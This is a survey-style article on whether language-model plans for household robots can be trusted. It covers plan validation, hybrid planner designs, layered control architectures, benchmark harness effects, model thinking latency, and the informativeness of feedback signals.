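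STRIPS proved that its plan would reach the goal if its description of the world was right, but a language model's plan comes with no such proof. The plan is a likely continuation of the context, so different wording or a different photograph can change it. Testing gives limited reassurance. A robot that fails at random on 3% of its attempts still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰), and those 100 attempts are weak evidence of how it would perform in a kitchen that differs from the test kitchen.

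## Can a language model's plan be trusted without a separate check?

A plan that comes without a proof may still be correct. Suppose the milk robot is standing at the counter, and a language model writes this plan:

1. Pick up the carton.
2. Drive to the refrigerator.
3. Open the door.
4. Set the carton on the shelf.
5. Close the door.

A person could follow this plan, but the one-armed robot gets stuck at step 3 because its only gripper is holding the carton. A better plan would be to drive to the refrigerator, open the door, drive back, pick up the carton, return and set it on the shelf. The robot can carry out every step of that plan, but it doesn't reach the goal because the door is left open.

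*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A plan is *executable* if each action is possible in the situation that the earlier actions produce. It is *valid* if it is executable and the final situation satisfies the goal. A plan can sound sensible without meeting either definition.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A program starts with a description of the initial situation, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and compares the final result with the goal. Checking a seven-step plan takes seven tests and one comparison. Finding one could mean searching ten million sequences if the robot has ten possible actions at every step. Researchers usually write the descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), whose actions have preconditions and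 effects like the operators in STRIPS. A *domain file* defines the actions, and a *problem file* lists the objects, the initial situation and the goal.

### The case against language models as planners

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can propose plans but can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. They distinguished knowing what a task involves from assembling the steps so that they don't interfere with one another. In the five-step milk plan, for example, every step belongs to the task, but picking up the carton first makes it impossible to open the door.

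Much of their evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests. Its best-known part has 600 problems about rearranging three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them when its prompt included a worked example. The researchers then changed the names but kept the rules. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), for example, "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% with misleading names like these and to 2% with random ones.

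Renaming the terms in a planning problem makes no difference to a classical planner, a search program like STRIPS. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems to a planning competition in 1998 to check that the planners didn't depend on a particular subject. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the language models were probably retrieving plans similar to ones in their training text.

Some researchers also doubted that a model could improve by criticising its own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that linked points had different colours. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Its results got worse when it reviewed its own answers, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

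### What reasoning models changed

The scores rose sharply once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems when the names were ordinary, 52.8% when they were misleading and 37.3% when they were random. It was still less reliable than Fast Downward, a classical planner. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Fast Downward solved all 600 misleadingly named problems in about a quarter of a second each.

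Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight subjects, including transport, painting floor tiles and stacking up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

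| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle under the random names, so its memory of similar puzzles may have helped. But in the four subjects it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after the renaming, which is hard to explain by retrieval of familiar plans.

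The best current language models can produce valid plans, despite claims that they can't, but nothing guarantees that any given plan is valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues needed the plan validator VAL to identify the plans that worked. A language model that fails may return a wrong plan that looks just like a correct one, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so the robot can ask for help.

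A model's failures are also hard to predict. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could arrange more than 100 blocks in the fewest possible moves. As the problems grew, it began to fail on some while still solving others perfectly, so there was no gradual decline in quality to warn of failure.

Two models of similar age can also differ greatly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.4 solved 33% of blocks problems with misleading names, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%. Another language model graded those answers, so the figures are less certain than figures from VAL. The amount of reasoning a model does can produce a gap this large. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning in Bangla, turning on reasoning raised one model's share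 of correct plans from 19.5% to 76.9%.

Some tasks have no valid plan, and a robot should recognise them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten such tasks among their 50, and the models they tested recognised them in fewer than 10% of attempts. At least some of those models were old and small, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best model in *BANGLAPLAN* correctly answered 98.7% of the questions, which included impossible requests.

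The experiment also compared planning with acting. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but the best result was 40% when models acted one step at a time. Acting should have been no harder, because an agent could have requested the full description, written the same plan and carried it out. But the agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failed attempts ended when the agent tried an impossible action, which ended the attempt under the rules.

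### Translating the problem for a planner

One way to get a guarantee is to give the search to a classical planner. In *LLM+P* (2023), by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, the language model acts as a translator:

1. A human expert writes the domain file, which defines what the robot can do.
2. The language model turns the user's request into a problem file, using one worked example as a guide.
3. A classical planner searches for a plan.
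4. The language model translates the plan back into ordinary language, or the robot carries it out directly.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven types of problem. On blocks problems, GPT-4 alone wrote a correct plan 30% of the time, compared with 90% for LLM+P. On bartending problems, the rates were zero and 100%, counting any correct plan. They also had a real robot take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4's own plan delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, with a travel cost of 31. The planner's route stopped at the can on the way, which reduced the travel cost to 22.

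But LLM+P solved none of the floor-painting tasks. Most of its failures came from errors in the problem file, such as a missing connection between two floor tiles. This omission makes the task look impossible, so the planner returns no plan. Other errors would be harder to notice. If the model writes that the refrigerator shelf has space when it is full of jars, the planner will produce a plan that is valid according to the file but relies on space that isn't there. If the model leaves "door shut" out of the goal, the planner can prove that its plan reaches the stated goal and still leave the refrigerator open.

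### Letting the model propose and critics reject

Kambhampati and colleagues preferred to let the language model guess the plan. In their design, LLM-Modulo, a set of *critics* examines each proposal. A critic can be a program like VAL, a simulator, or a language model that judges matters of style. If a critic finds a fault, the software sends the objection back to the model, which tries again. For the milk robot, this could take three rounds:

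| Round | Proposed plan | Critic's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the carton, drive to the refrigerator, open the door, set the carton on the shelf, close the door | Step 3 is impossible because the gripper is full |
| 2 | Drive to the refrigerator, open the door, drive back, pick up the carton, return, set it on the shelf | Every step is possible, but the door is open at the end |
| 3 | The same steps, then close the door | Accepted |

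If the critics that check correctness are reliable, the system never accepts an invalid plan. It can still fail to find a valid plan, because the model has to propose one first. With the plan validator VAL as the critic, success on blocks problems rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but only to about 10% when the names in the problems were misleading. Those results are from the GPT-4 period, and a current model would start with much better plans.

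The critic accepted the third plan using a description of the kitchen. If that description omits the jars, the robot will arrive with the carton and find no room for it. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that passing VAL shows a plan is correct only under VAL's model of the task, and that somebody has to write that model or the simulator that replaces it.

Both designs therefore bring back the difficulties of hand-written rules, because people still have to list preconditions and side effects even though they don't have to write the order of the steps. *SokoBench* (2026), which tested language models on box-pushing puzzles, gave its planner a domain file that people had written and verified. That is reasonable for a puzzle with a few fixed rules, but a kitchen involves far more rules.

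A language model can write the domain file too. La Malfa and colleagues had language models write both files and repair them using error reports from a validator. With this system, GPT-5.4 went from 33% to 100% on the misleadingly named blocks problems. Those problems come with complete rules, but in a home the model would have to work out the rules itself. A validator can check a plan only against the model's description of the kitchen, so it can't detect where that description is wrong.

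### Plans that run and still go wrong

A description can be detailed enough for a robot to carry out a plan and still leave out what makes the plan dangerous. Suppose a robot cuts raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then slices salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. It can complete every step without triggering an error, but the salad may make someone ill.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, use the term *latent failure* for an error that doesn't stop the plan when it happens but spoils the result later. An *immediate failure*, such as chopping without a knife in hand, blocks the next action. The researchers built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and asked six language models to write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks.

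The simulator tracks contamination. If raw meat touches a board, the board becomes contaminated, and so does the next food that touches it. At the end, the simulator checks whether any contaminated food was served and whether an appliance is still on. The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had these problems, and a plan can have both.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure |
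|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 |

The three open-weight models made errors in at least 99 of their plans. These figures probably understate what the models could do, because GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort and two of the open-weight models ran with reasoning off. A prompt that made GPT-5.4 predict the effects of each step raised the number of its error-free plans from 13 to 54. But Lu and colleagues also raised its reasoning effort for that test, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase.

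Self-criticism worked better than it had for GPT-4. When the models reviewed their draft plans against a checklist, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 11 error-free plans to 44, and GPT-5.4 from 13 to 35. The weaker models hardly improved. People wrote the checklist, which included washing hands after touching raw meat and turning off the stove, so the models didn't find all of these hazards on their own.

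Feedback during the task didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-5.4 used ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, the simulator reported the state after every step. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The model got no warning of latent failures from these reports, and its extra actions created more chances for them. Checks after each action, such as the comparison of desired and actual conditions in *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), would also miss a dirty board if nobody listed a clean board among the desired conditions.

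LLM+P failed on all 100 tasks because its translations couldn't capture the kitchen's unstated constraints. The simulator detects contamination only because people included it in the model of the kitchen. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the definitions, and Lu and colleagues corrected them by hand. If they had left out allergies, a plan that used the same knife for peanut butter and an allergic guest's sandwich would pass the simulator's check.

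### A planner for the route, a language model for the obstacles

A robot can also divide its planning so that the formal description covers only what is easy to describe. *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents EPoG, a system that does this with a *scene graph*. The graph is a tree that records the rooms in the house, the furniture in each room, and the objects on or inside the furniture.

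For the milk task, the current graph would link the carton to the counter, and the goal graph would link it to the refrigerator. The planner searches for the smallest set of changes that turns one graph into the other. Each change corresponds to an action, so removing the link to the counter means picking up the carton, and adding a link to the refrigerator means putting it there. The planner then orders the actions to keep the robot's travel short. If the carton's location is unknown, a language model suggests a likely place, and the planner revises the graph when the robot looks there.

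Before each action, separate software tries to calculate a safe movement, so the graph doesn't have to include every way a jar might block an arm. If the software reports that the carton would hit a jar, the language model proposes a local repair: put the carton down, move the jar, pick up the carton and try again.

Yang and colleagues tested EPoG in 46 simulated homes, each with two obstacles or similar complications.

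| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17.4% |
| Explore the home first, then use the language model | 41.3% |
| EPoG | 91.3% |
| Explore first, then use a planner with hand-written rules for complications | 100% |

Hand-written rules gave the highest success rate, but the complications came from only four known types. EPoG needed no specific rules for these types and cut travel by about 36% compared with the hand-written rules. Its four failures occurred when several complications combined. The simulation also made perception easy, because a robot that entered a room could immediately identify everything outside closed containers. A real robot might record the carton in the wrong part of the graph, and the planner would then work from that mistake.

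### A checker that learns its model

Developers can also train a neural network to predict a plan's effects, so they don't have to write out the effects of every action by hand. *Verify2Act* (2026) uses such a network, called a *world model*, to predict the result of each proposed plan and score that result against the goal. On its robot tasks, a general-purpose model's plans were already correct 93% of the time without this check, and 100% of the time with it.

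The quality of the world model mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced it with a different one, the system couldn't verify 38% of its plans within the allowed number of attempts, and the robot carried them out anyway. Those unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for plans that passed the new model's check, so passing the check was no evidence that a plan would work.

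## How does a plan become motion, and what happens while the model thinks?

Suppose the milk robot's plan has passed every check and its next step is "pick up the carton". Motors can't act on those words. They need a stream of positions or forces that changes as the arm sags under the weight or the carton starts to slip. A model that takes ten seconds to choose a step can't supply that stream, so roboticists divide control into layers that run at different speeds.

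### Three speeds in the 1990s

How quickly a layer has to respond depends on how far things move between its decisions. For a robot that drives through a kitchen at half a metre a second, the distances are:

| Time between decisions | Distance travelled |
|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 2.5 mm |
| 0.1 seconds | 5 cm |
| 1 second | 50 cm |
| 10 seconds | 5 m |

A planner that decides every ten seconds is too slow to stop the robot from running over its owner's foot, while a routine that must decide within 5 milliseconds has no time to search for a plan.

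*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, describes 3T, a 1990s design named after its three tiers. The bottom tier contains skills, such as avoiding obstacles, that repeat their calculations every few milliseconds. The middle tier, the *sequencer*, works in tenths of a second and switches sets of skills on and off. The top tier, the planner, takes seconds to tens of seconds to reason about goals, resources and deadlines.

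Their example is a repair robot on a space station. The planner produces a list of tasks, one of which is to attach the robot to the hull at a certain site. The sequencer has two stored methods for this. If the hull is magnetic, the robot approaches and attaches itself with a magnet. Otherwise, it uses a gripper. The sequencer switches on the skills for the right method, along with an *event monitor*, a small routine that reports when a particular condition becomes true. The skills then steer the robot directly from its sensors. When the monitor reports that the robot has docked, the sequencer starts the next step.

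The tiers also divide the work of handling faults. In a simulation of the space station, users could disable one of the robot's arms during a task. The sequencer switched to another arm, and the planner then reassigned the arms for later tasks. After enough faults, the planner abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

Bonasso and colleagues held that software should be a skill if it must run in a tight loop. Slow software should not be a skill, because other skills would have to wait for its answer. They also insisted that all three tiers run at the same time, so that the robot can keep avoiding obstacles while the planner is still working.

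Gat built a similar system, and at least three groups arrived at this structure more or less independently. He points out that "fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If a kitchen changed slowly enough, or a planner were fast enough, the planner could control the motors directly. In his experience, nobody could build a planner that fast for realistic surroundings.

Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, shows how little each layer may need to do. Its fastest layer slowed the robot as soon as any echo suggested an obstacle, but sped it up only gradually, since a single clear reading could be false. When an obstacle was straight ahead, this layer had no basis for choosing which way to turn, so the sequencer chose. The slowest layer located Alfred in a maze by comparing the turns it had made along the walls with a map, until only one location fitted.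 Alfred was the only robot to finish the maze event. Gat called its planning trivial by the standards of artificial intelligence and considered this an advantage of the design.

### The same division with learned models

Many roboticists now name the layers after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. A general-purpose model that decides what to do is "System 2". A vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns the decision into movements is "System 1". Some add a "System 0" for the motor controller, which keeps the joints following the intended motion or keeps a humanoid balanced.

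The first vision-language-action model (VLA), RT-2, was slow for controlling a robot's motion. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and ran on four AI chips outside the robot. According to Williams, it produced one to three commands a second. A gripper moving at 20 cm a second would travel between 7 and 20 cm between commands.

Helix, which Figure AI announced in 2025, splits the work between two models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Helix's slow model interprets the camera images and the request, then passes its conclusions as a list of numbers to a fast *policy*. In robotics, a policy is anything that turns observations into actions. This one combines the numbers with what the robot sees and issues 200 commands a second. At that rate, the same gripper would move 1 mm between commands.

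| Job | 3T | A layered robot today |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to do | Planner: seconds to tens of seconds | General-purpose model: seconds or more |
| Choose how to do it | Sequencer: tenths of a second | VLA: from 1 to 3 commands a second (largest RT-2) to 200 (Helix) |
| Keep the motors on course | Skills: milliseconds | Motor controller: usually faster than the VLA |

A VLA corresponds only approximately to 3T's sequencer. The sequencer chose among skills by following written procedures, whereas a VLA has learned its movements from recordings and does much of the work that 3T left to its skills.

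Some robots have no middle layer. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* connected GPT-6 Astra directly to the existing controllers of a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Astra set targets for the arm joints, opened and closed the hands, and chose a walking speed and direction. The robot's own controllers moved the legs.

### A language model as the policy

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a general-purpose model could choose every movement without further training and without a VLA beneath it. They used RoboDojo, whose 42 simulated tasks fall into five groups. Each turn had four steps:

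1. The model received the instruction, a description of the task and its scoring, three camera images, and the measured position of both arms.
2. It named a target position, angle or gripper opening for one arm or both.
3. Ordinary software rejected the target if it was out of reach. Otherwise it planned a path for the joints and sent the arms 25 commands a second.
4. The next observation included how far the gripper had ended up from its target.

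The model had to judge distances from the images, since it received no depth measurements or object positions. Astra made 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in all, and succeeded in 22.48%. This beat all 40 publicly listed policies that developers had trained on robot data. The best of them, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%.

Two other large language models almost always failed in the same harness. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of its 2,100 attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% of its 420.

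Astra's narrow lead over DM0.5 hides large differences between the groups.

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open (unfamiliar instructions in words or images) | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long-horizon (many steps) | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Without the Open group, DM0.5 would have led, 23.7% to 20.4%. The comparison also slightly favoured Astra because the public policies had not received the written task descriptions.

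Astra did best when the difficulty was in understanding the task. It arranged number blocks to make the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, against 4.7% for the best public policy. It also solved an equation with blocks in 40% of attempts, which no public policy ever did. The best public policies did better when success depended on exact movements. The best policy built a tower in 78.7% of attempts, against 2% for Astra, and put tubes into a rack in 59.3%, which Astra never did. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a tile game, Astra correctly picked the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, while the best policy completed it in 90% of attempts.

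Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Astra lacked physical knowledge, misjudged the images or had a poor interface to the arms. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the difficulty by using tasks that were easy to understand but required moving and rotating objects precisely. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of these. It reached 26.92% on RoboDojo with their own harness.

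Astra corrected some errors by looking again after each movement. Zhang and colleagues chose eight scenes in which it had picked up the right object, then altered its camera images or movements without explaining the change. It still succeeded in all eight with every image upside down, and in six with left and right swapped. When the software shifted every movement by about 10 cm in a random direction, it succeeded in three. One attempt per scene is too few to rank these conditions. Astra could also have succeeded through ordinary closed-loop correction, without working out what had changed.

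### How much depends on the harness

Wang and colleagues suspected that the harness caused much of Astra's apparent clumsiness. Their study, *JustRUA*, started from the harness Zhang and colleagues had used and added changes one at a time. Because 2,100 attempts were too expensive to repeat for every version, they chose 111 that covered all 42 tasks, with extra attempts at the tasks whose results varied most. The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

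| Change, added to those above | Overall | Precision | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 | 12.7 | not given |
| Keep every image from the episode | 34.7 | 9.4 | $3.76 |
| Stop each motion after 20 control steps | 38.0 | 25.0 | $4.94 |
| Report finger positions and forces | 39.8 | 19.7 | $5.51 |
| Add estimated depth | 42.4 | 20.6 | $7.74 |
| Let the model run code, and remove the limit of 100 decisions | 50.3 | 29.1 | $12.53 |

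(The Precision score for the original harness comes from the full 2,100 attempts.)

The original harness kept only the last two sets of images. With the full record, the model could still refer to an object that the arm now hid from view.

The next change shortened each movement. Wang and colleagues noticed that the path planning software sometimes produced a large, unreasonable motion. In the original harness, the arm finished that motion before the model received another image. They therefore stopped every motion after 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds, and discarded the rest. The model then received new images and a note of how much of the planned motion the arm had completed, and it could continue towards the same target or choose another. This did not make the path planner more accurate, but it limited how far the arm could go wrong before the model received new images.

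This change raised the Precision score from 9.4 to 25.0. Since the group has eight tasks, the gain equals one task going from constant failure to constant success, plus a quarter of another. Luck may account for part of the rise, because Wang and colleagues ran each version only once and the score fell to 19.7 when they added the finger readings. The benefit is still plausible, because a small error ruins a precise task and the model could now correct it sooner.

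The depth estimates helped even though they were wrong by tens of centimetres. A separate program produced them from the ordinary camera images, and they mostly put nearer and farther surfaces in the right order. In the 42 episodes that Wang and colleagues reviewed closely, the number of times a gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16.

Several other plausible improvements didn't help. When the model gave its targets as distances from the arm's current position, the overall score dropped from 38.0 to 33.9, and in the reviewed episodes the arm struck objects 20 times instead of 7. Letting the model decide how long each motion should last, from 3 to 32 control steps, left the overall score at 37.9 but cut Precision to 14.4. Low reasoning effort before each move scored 33.3 and medium scored 38.0, but high effort brought no further gain, at 37.4.

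### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

The joint research team tested whether Astra would do better with a VLA handling the movements. They used a version of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, that had been trained further on RoboDojo.

In the open-loop pairing, Astra set a smaller goal and the VLA carried out its movements without review. In the closed-loop pairing, the VLA proposed movements, and Astra could accept, change or reject them before the arms moved. The cost column assumes about $1 per million tokens, the team's rule of thumb. The rate is low because about 98% of the tokens were repeated input, which is cheaper to process.

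| Arrangement | Success | Tokens (millions) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 6.91% | none from Astra | none from Astra |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.560 | $2.60 |
| Open-loop pairing | 5.83% | 0.387 | $0.40 |
| Closed-loop pairing, one movement per review | 23.61% | 7.664 | $7.70 |
| Closed-loop pairing, four movements per review | 25.83% | 2.796 | $2.80 |
| Closed-loop pairing, with demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.335 | $19.30 |

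In the open-loop pairing, a smart planner, Astra, on top of a weak VLA did no better than the VLA alone, because the VLA failed at the movements and Astra couldn't correct them. The pairing did better when Astra could review the movements in a closed loop, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Astra could also replace a movement with one of its own, so it was partly doing the VLA's job.

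Reviewing four movements at a time used 64% fewer tokens than reviewing each one, and didn't lower success. But when Astra controlled the arms alone, having to specify four movements in advance every time lowered its success from 15.56% to 11.39%. When it could choose between one and four, success rose to 20.00%, and it used less than half as many tokens as when it chose one movement at a time. A model can safely plan several movements through empty space, but it needs to look again just before it closes the gripper.

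This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that letting a model set the length freely brought no overall gain, because their model set how much of one motion to carry out, while the joint team's model set how many separate movements to request.

Astra also succeeded more often when it gave the gripper's position and ordinary software worked out the joint angles (15.56% of attempts) than when it had to specify every angle itself (9.72%). Converting a position into joint angles is a routine calculation, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

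### One model, many scores

The harness can therefore affect how capable a model appears. Astra alone succeeded in 15.56% of RoboDojo attempts in the joint team's basic harness, 22.48% in Zhang and colleagues' harness, and 26.92% in Zhou and colleagues'. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes another harness, in which the same model reached 57.74% without task-specific training.

Software agents also show this effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a programming test on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of problems in one harness and 55.4% in another. Six leading models in a single harness differed by only 4.9 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar ability. That condition is important, because Astra outperformed GPT-5.5, which failed almost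 completely with the same tools.

Astra soon lost its lead on RoboDojo. By 1 December 2026, a learned policy called WorldScapePolicy2.5-Preview led the main simulation leaderboard with 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists another learned policy, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, at 35.0% in November. Both scored well above DM0.5, the best public policy in September.

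Agents with more elaborate harnesses have succeeded much more often. *LEAP* (2026) presents a robot that carries out a plan only if a proof checker certifies it. An attempt counts as a failure if no plan is certified. The robot succeeded in 73.8% of 420 attempts. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports a success rate of 84.42%, including 91.5% on the Precision tasks where Astra scored 4%.

These figures are not a fair ranking. *PyRUA-REAL* warns that the entries in its comparison did not all use the same random seeds, which set the details of each scene. Some agents also received hints that others did not. According to *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), RoboDojo published rules for agents on 14 November and stopped ranking entries that broke them, for example by putting a solution guide for a particular task in the prompt. A newer test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models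 drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gives every model the same practice. Each model practises a task five times on a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes.

Newer models have also narrowed the gap between understanding a task and carrying it out. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of several robot benchmarks, ranked language models first and second in November, ahead of every specialised policy. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success had risen 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. A 21-fold increase in the odds, from 1:9 to 21:9, would raise a 10% chance of success to 70%. But Playground noted that robots were still slow.

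### The egg and the clock

RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, depending on the task. The joint research team found that Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation per attempt. Even if the model were 100 times faster, its computation would still take 33 seconds, about as long as the arms move.

Other systems show the same imbalance. *ReWeave* (2026) reports the average time for each task, including the time to run the simulator. Stacking bowls took about 26 minutes for 593 simulator steps, which is 24 seconds of motion at 25 steps a second. Pushing a T-shaped block into place took almost two hours for about 17 seconds of motion. The agent succeeded in nine of ten attempts at the first task and eight of ten at the second, but these success rates don't account for the time taken.

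While the model thinks, the simulator pauses everything, including falling objects, flowing water and moving conveyor belts. An object on a real belt moving at 10 cm a second would travel a metre if the model thought for ten seconds. In the paused simulation, it stays exactly where the last image showed it. Developers therefore have little reason to make a model decide quickly, and good reason to let it look and think more often. The 20-step limit in *JustRUA* raised the score partly by adding pauses. Episodes averaged about 68 decisions, each followed by at most 0.8 seconds of motion, so the arm moved for less than a minute in total. Wang and colleagues reported the cost of each episode but deliberately left out the time, because they wanted to measure what the system could do and were not yet deploying it.

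A physical robot's surroundings can keep changing while the model thinks. When the joint team used Astra to control the real G1 humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour. At that rate, Astra was thinking for at least 54 minutes, and the robot was moving for a small part of the rest.

To show the effect of this delay, the team built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model thinks. In one test, Astra watched an egg in a pan through the robot's head camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, and the egg had charred by the time the robot turned off the burner, about 90 seconds after the egg had set.

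Pausing a simulator while the model thinks can change a test's result. Suppose an egg stays edible for 30 seconds after it sets. The arm needs 20 seconds to reach the knob and turn it, and the model needs 70 seconds to think along the way. If the simulator pauses during that thinking, the egg cooks for another 20 seconds and the robot passes the test. If the clock keeps running, the egg cooks for another 90 seconds and burns, even though the model made the same decisions.

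A test's definition of success can also hide the problem. The joint team examined a bacon-frying task from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household chores. The simulator marks the bacon as cooked once it has been hot enough and keeps that mark even if the bacon then burns, so a robot that took far too long would still pass.

Letting the clock run while the model thinks also has drawbacks. The computer has to keep simulating the flames and water, and the score depends on how busy the model's servers are. Some tests instead advance the clock by a fixed amount for each token the model produces. This makes the results repeatable, but the fixed amount may be more or less than the time the model actually takes to produce a token.

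### Keeping the robot useful during a pause

Delay does little harm if nothing changes in the meantime. A milk robot that stands still for ten seconds in a quiet kitchen takes longer to finish. If it thinks for ten seconds while pouring 50 millilitres of milk a second, it will pour another half litre before it reacts. Late information also limits how strongly a robot can safely correct an error, as the corridor calculation showed.

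One remedy is for the model to do its thinking beforehand. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to play a simulated piano with two robotic hands. Astra wrote a program that sent commands to 45 joints every 0.05 seconds, and improved it over several practice runs. Once the music started, the program could keep time because it didn't have to wait for the model. But a program written in advance can respond only to what its author anticipated, which was also a limit of *Code as Policies*.

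Another remedy, used in 3T, is to let a fast layer wait for the important event. For the egg, the slow model would specify in advance that the burner should be turned off when the egg sets. A small monitor would then watch the pan and trigger the action without another call to the model. This would save the 8 seconds of deliberation, but the arm would still need time to reach the knob, so the monitor might need to trigger slightly early. This approach also requires a reliable way to detect a set egg, which is harder than detecting that a robot has docked.

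Roboticists disagree about whether the layers will remain separate. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could become good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that Astra would take over everything, because it is too slow and doesn't react well to sudden changes. Faster chips and smaller models could weaken that objection. Playground projects that if progress continues at its recent pace, within a year the best system will finish most of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, though each will take minutes rather than seconds. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so a robot that relies on it would probably still need its own small model in case the internet connection failed.

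## What happens when the feedback is weak or ignored?

A faster model would shorten the robot's wait, but each decision would still depend on the feedback from the last action. If the milk robot's grasping skill returns "finished" whether or not it has the carton, the loop looks closed, but the result doesn't help the model choose its next action.

### How much a signal can reveal

A signal is informative if it is more likely after a success than after a failure, or the other way round. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect:

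odds of success after the signal = odds before it × p(signal | success) / p(signal | failure).

Suppose a grasp works 80% of the time, so the odds of success are 4 to 1. A camera check reports success after 90% of good grasps and 10% of failed ones, so a success report is 9 times as likely after a good grasp as after a failed one. The report therefore raises the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%. If the robot instead receives "finished" after every grasp, the message is equally likely whether the grasp worked or failed, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

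When the skill is harder, a report of success from the same check is less reliable. If the grasp works only 20% of the time, the odds that a reported success is real are 9 to 4, or 69%, so almost a third of the reported successes are false.

The table lists common kinds of feedback, starting with those that depend most on the state of the world and least on anyone's judgement.

| Feedback | Milk robot example | Can reveal | Can miss |
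|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | The fingers stopped 7 cm apart, with force on both | Something is in the gripper | Whether it is the milk |
| Program or tool error | "Target out of reach" | The action didn't run, and perhaps why | An action that ran but didn't help |
| Success detector | A model judges from a photograph that the carton is on the shelf | Whether a whole step seems to have worked | Anything the camera can't see |
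| Human comment | "That's the oat milk" | A mistake about what the person wanted | Anything the person didn't notice |
| The model's own critique | The model rereads its record and finds no step for closing the door | Gaps and contradictions in the record | Facts that never entered the record |

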